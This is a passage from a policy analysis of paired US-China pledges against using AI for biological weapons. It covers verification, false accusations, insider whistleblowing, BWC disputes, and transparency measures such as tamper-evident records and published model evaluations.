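Ambiguity can produce many false accusations even when reviewers are usually right. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 sensitive projects are weapons work and that reviewers judge 90 percent of each kind correctly. They would flag 18 weapons projects and 98 honest ones, so only about one flagged project in six would be a real violation. This problem arises whenever honest projects greatly outnumber weapons work.

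Company records may still be valuable, because a long series of questions can reveal more about a project than a satellite photograph of a laboratory. Anthropic says researchers accidentally disclosed secrets to Claude. But by publishing its methods, the company gave careful governments another reason to keep sensitive work on their own computers.

The controls that produced this evidence are mostly voluntary in the United States. In the newsletter article *Anthropic report*, US physician Gounder (2026) points out that no legal safeguards backed the company's actions. A pledge could at least require developers to check whether their AI systems are helping state weapons programs.

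### Biodefense and the accusations already made

The United States and China would make these pledges after years of accusing each other over biological research. In compliance reports in the early 2020s, the US State Department raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions because the work could be used for weapons as well as medicine. It also said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated an earlier biological weapons program, which China says it has never had.

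During the covid-19 pandemic, Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that the virus might have come from the US Army's research center at Fort Detrick, and called for an international investigation there. Some US officials blamed a laboratory in Wuhan. In March 2022 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries and demanded an explanation. The US government answered that it had helped foreign laboratories with public health and the safe storage of pathogens.

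Russia took similar charges about laboratories in Ukraine to the UN Security Council that November, using the complaint procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The vote did not ease the suspicions of governments that already believed the charges.

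The accusations in these disputes are not equally credible, but they would affect how each government interpreted new information about AI. If the United States announced that its biodefense scientists had access to models without the usual safeguards, Chinese officials could say this confirmed their claims about Fort Detrick. US officials would probably react similarly to news of an unfiltered model at a Chinese military medical institute.

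Each government could reduce the ambiguity, without restricting defensive research, by announcing in advance who may have looser safeguards and who reviews their work. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, but they could at least ask whether a suspicious project had gone through the announced procedure.

### How few people a hidden program might need

Most of what outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons program came from people who had worked in it. If AI lets a government do the same work with a smaller staff, fewer people will be able to reveal it.

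Suppose that each person who knows a program's purpose has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it each year. If 200 people know, the chance of exposure in a given year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^200, or about 9.5 percent. Over ten years it is about 63 percent. If AI reduced the group to 20 people and the work to four years, the chance of exposure over those four years would be about 4 percent.

In the earlier detection model with *d* = 0.9, a pledge holds only if the yearly gain from cheating, *g*, is at most 9*pb*, where *p* is the yearly chance of detection and *b* is the yearly value of restraint. With 200 insiders, *g* could be as high as about 0.86*b*. With 20, the limit falls to about 0.09*b*, so even a small gain would make cheating worthwhile.

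These figures are illustrative, and they probably overstate what AI can do for a weapons program. After designing a weapon on a computer, people still have to make it, test it and plan how to deliver it, which takes equipment and more staff. Intelligence agencies have a better chance of noticing those stages, and the BWC clearly bans them. The promise not to use AI even for work done only on a computer would be the hardest to check.

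A country that cheats might also lose less from being caught than the model assumes. The United States did not restart its own program over the Soviet violation and probably would not over a Chinese one, so any loss to China would have to come from sanctions, an end to scientific cooperation or public embarrassment. Sanctions would be a weaker threat than they were over hacking in 2015, because China is already under heavy restrictions on advanced chips.

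Legal protection for scientists who report violations would help by making each one more likely to come forward. A government might let them report to its own inspectors, but neither government is likely to protect someone who takes classified information to the other.

### Talk of AI dominance and what Beijing might conclude

Paxton warns that talk of AI dominance could change Beijing's view of US intentions, because governments may form their suspicions for reasons that have little to do with laboratories. He starts from the point that biological weapons serve a larger aim of the state, such as security, prestige or the survival of a regime, so leaders' intentions can change well before any scientist does anything suspicious.

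He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to explain how distrust could spread from AI to biology. Jervis argued that leaders act more on their interpretation of ambiguous signals than on objective facts, and tend to assume the worst about a rival. He cites Americans as different as Senator Ted Cruz and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as wanting to keep the lead in AI and deny its benefits to China. He also notes that prominent figures put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

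If Chinese leaders did become more suspicious, they might respond with preparations that they considered defensive but Americans would see as a threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

The general mechanism is plausible, since Soviet officers disbelieved US assurances after 1969 even though the United States had given up its biological weapons. Evidence for this spillover is thinner. In May 2026 an opinion writer for the conservative US website Townhall described meeting Chinese Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists. They complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing power and the blacklisting of companies, then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. In the writer's account, they felt shut out of a technology and did not mention a biological threat.

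This account comes from one supporter of the US restrictions, and advisers might not share their government's worst fears with an American visitor. The Chinese charges about US laboratories are several years old, so Beijing's suspicion did not begin with AI. Talk of dominance could make those charges seem more credible in China.

A pledge would only partly solve this problem. A Chinese official who assumes the worst would dismiss an American promise as empty. But officials in Beijing who doubt that the United States wants biological weapons could cite the promise, especially if the president had made it and US agencies had published the orders that carried it out. US leaders could also say plainly that the lead they want in AI does not extend to biological weapons, without giving up anything they have said they want.

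### Lewis's objections applied to paired pledges

Some of James Lewis's reasons for calling an international agreement unrealistic apply to treaties but not to paired pledges. He expects negotiations to become harder with every country that joins, and thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to start. But he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to insist on taking part. Two governments can make matching pledges without agreeing on who else should take part, and others can copy them later, but the two governments' pledges would not cover Russia.

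Lewis considers a shared sense of danger necessary, but it matters less if each government promises only not to do something it says it has no intention of doing. The two governments would need to agree more closely on the rules for developers, because they would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to test or withhold.

His warning that China might use negotiations to slow US progress also applies more to some promises than others. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would not slow the development of better general models, but a duty to test every model before release could, particularly if only one government enforced it. Both governments could reduce that risk by starting on the same date and publishing their enforcement orders.

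Lewis's objection about dual-use equipment also applies to paired pledges. He notes that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce the weapons. He adds that remote verification is difficult without the other side's consent, and cites the US bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998. Lewis links the plant to biological weapons, but the United States said at the time that it was linked to chemical weapons. The attack still illustrates the danger of acting on satellite images and a soil sample.

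Lewis's last objection is that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. They are unpredictable and can infect the attacker, and he argues that AI helps with design without removing these drawbacks. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, so he overstates the case when he says that nobody has used them apart from two small attacks. His main point is still consistent with the view of Nixon's advisers, who saw little military value in the weapons in 1969.

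If that is right, a pledge is easier to keep, because a state would gain little by breaking it. The pledge is also less valuable to the other side, which had little to fear anyway. The Soviet Union's record counts against Lewis's view, because it invested in biological weapons for decades despite the same drawbacks. And if AI made the weapons more predictable to use, more governments might want them.

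Lewis is therefore persuasive about a verified treaty, but less so about a short promise that each government could make on its own. Neither would reveal a carefully hidden program.

### What each government could show

Christopher Park, who has worked on the BWC for the US State Department, asks in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study what a country could disclose without negotiations. He accepts that openness cannot prove that a country has no biological weapons program of any kind, but he thinks it could reduce concern about more specific activities.

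One of Park's proposals is for governments to publish their military doctrine and training materials on biological weapons. An army that planned to use these weapons on a large scale would need instructions and exercises, and many soldiers would have to know about them. Other governments could see whether the doctrine forbids the weapons, whether officers study the relevant law and what specialist units practice. Park says this material should not be very sensitive, since so many soldiers see it. He acknowledges that publication would not rule out small-scale use by special forces or an intelligence agency. A government could also publish one doctrine and secretly plan for another, though it would then have to hide the real plans from most of its own troops.

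His other proposal concerns biodefense and classified biological research. A government might refuse to describe the research, but it could explain how it keeps the work defensive, including which offices know about each project, who reviews it and who can stop it. The same approach would suit AI well. Each government could publish its procedure for giving a laboratory looser safeguards, including who signs the approval and how long it lasts.

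Park warns that more openness may not produce more confidence, because biological work is ambiguous, the audience is suspicious, and a rival may distort what it learns for propaganda. He still favors taking steps toward openness, because they are low-risk and do not depend on reciprocity. They would be worth more if several countries took them together.

With demonstrative verification, a government would describe its procedures and also offer evidence that it follows them. It could, for example, invite Chinese or American experts to examine the approval records for a few defensive projects. If the government chose the projects itself, it would choose harmless ones. If visitors could pick five at random from a declared list of fifty, they would have a 10 percent chance of picking any given false entry. Such a check would be useful but modest, and it would not reveal a project missing from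 the list.

Laboratories could also make their AI records harder to falsify. A computer can calculate a short code from a month of records, and the code will no longer match if anyone later changes them. A government could publish the codes without revealing the records, then open some of the records if a serious dispute arose. Investigators could check whether anyone had altered those records since the codes were published, but not whether a scientist had used another, unrecorded computer.

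Evidence does little good if it doesn't address the actual dispute, as happened with Russia's missile display in 2019. The two governments should therefore discuss beforehand what a visit needs to establish. For example, an AI laboratory could show that a filter worked on the day of a visit, but not that it worked on other days.

Published evaluations are easier to arrange because developers already test many models before release. An Anthropic risk report lists real-time filters, later monitoring and access controls among the company's protections against biological misuse. If developers in both countries used comparable tests and published the results, each government could judge whether the other took the problem seriously. The published results would have to omit details that might help someone build a weapon.

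Such tests measure what a model can do, not what anyone does with it. They are also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic said its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about newer models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a general AI system and a specialized biological tool may together have abilities that separate tests miss. A state laboratory could combine them in ways that no public test has tried.

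The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 could help after a suspicious event. Before the May summit, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reported that policy experts wanted talks on a hotline to calm tensions in an AI crisis. A government could also use the channel to ask about a troubling biological project before accusing the other side in public, or to explain a laboratory accident quickly, before the other side mistook an outbreak for an attack.

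Officials might reasonably hesitate to use the channel. A US question about a Chinese laboratory could reveal which company had noticed the work and how, and the laboratory could then move the work elsewhere. The Chinese government might also deny everything, as Gorbachev did. The channel would be safer for questions based on public information. It would be more useful if both sides agreed that biological cases counted as AI incidents, which the September announcements did not specify.

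### Cover and false comfort

A cheating government could use a new pledge to dismiss questions about its weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the BWC while preparing to violate it. But another pledge would add only a little more cover, because the United States and China already belong to the BWC and can point to their membership if accused. If the pledge came with yearly reports, a cheating government would also have to keep producing false ones that were consistent with each other.

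False comfort would be more dangerous. If US officials believed that China had given up using AI for biological weapons, they might spend less on vaccines, disease surveillance and intelligence, and Chinese officials might do the same. A secret program would then face weaker defenses than it would without the pledge. Both governments can avoid this by keeping their defenses, which they need anyway against natural epidemics and terrorists.

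If each side kept its vaccines and intelligence agencies, the pledges would also be more informative. A side that planned to cheat would gain little from being believed, so even a moderate burden, such as opening approval records to random checks, might deter it from making a false pledge.

A pledge could also lead to more false accusations. Once both governments had promised not to use AI in this way, any leaked transcript from a defensive laboratory could look like evidence of a broken promise. If one government then withdrew, relations might be worse than if it had promised nothing. Officials could reduce this risk by agreeing to ask privately for an explanation first, with a deadline for the reply. They would still need to be free to go public, because in the Soviet case private protests brought more than a year of denials.
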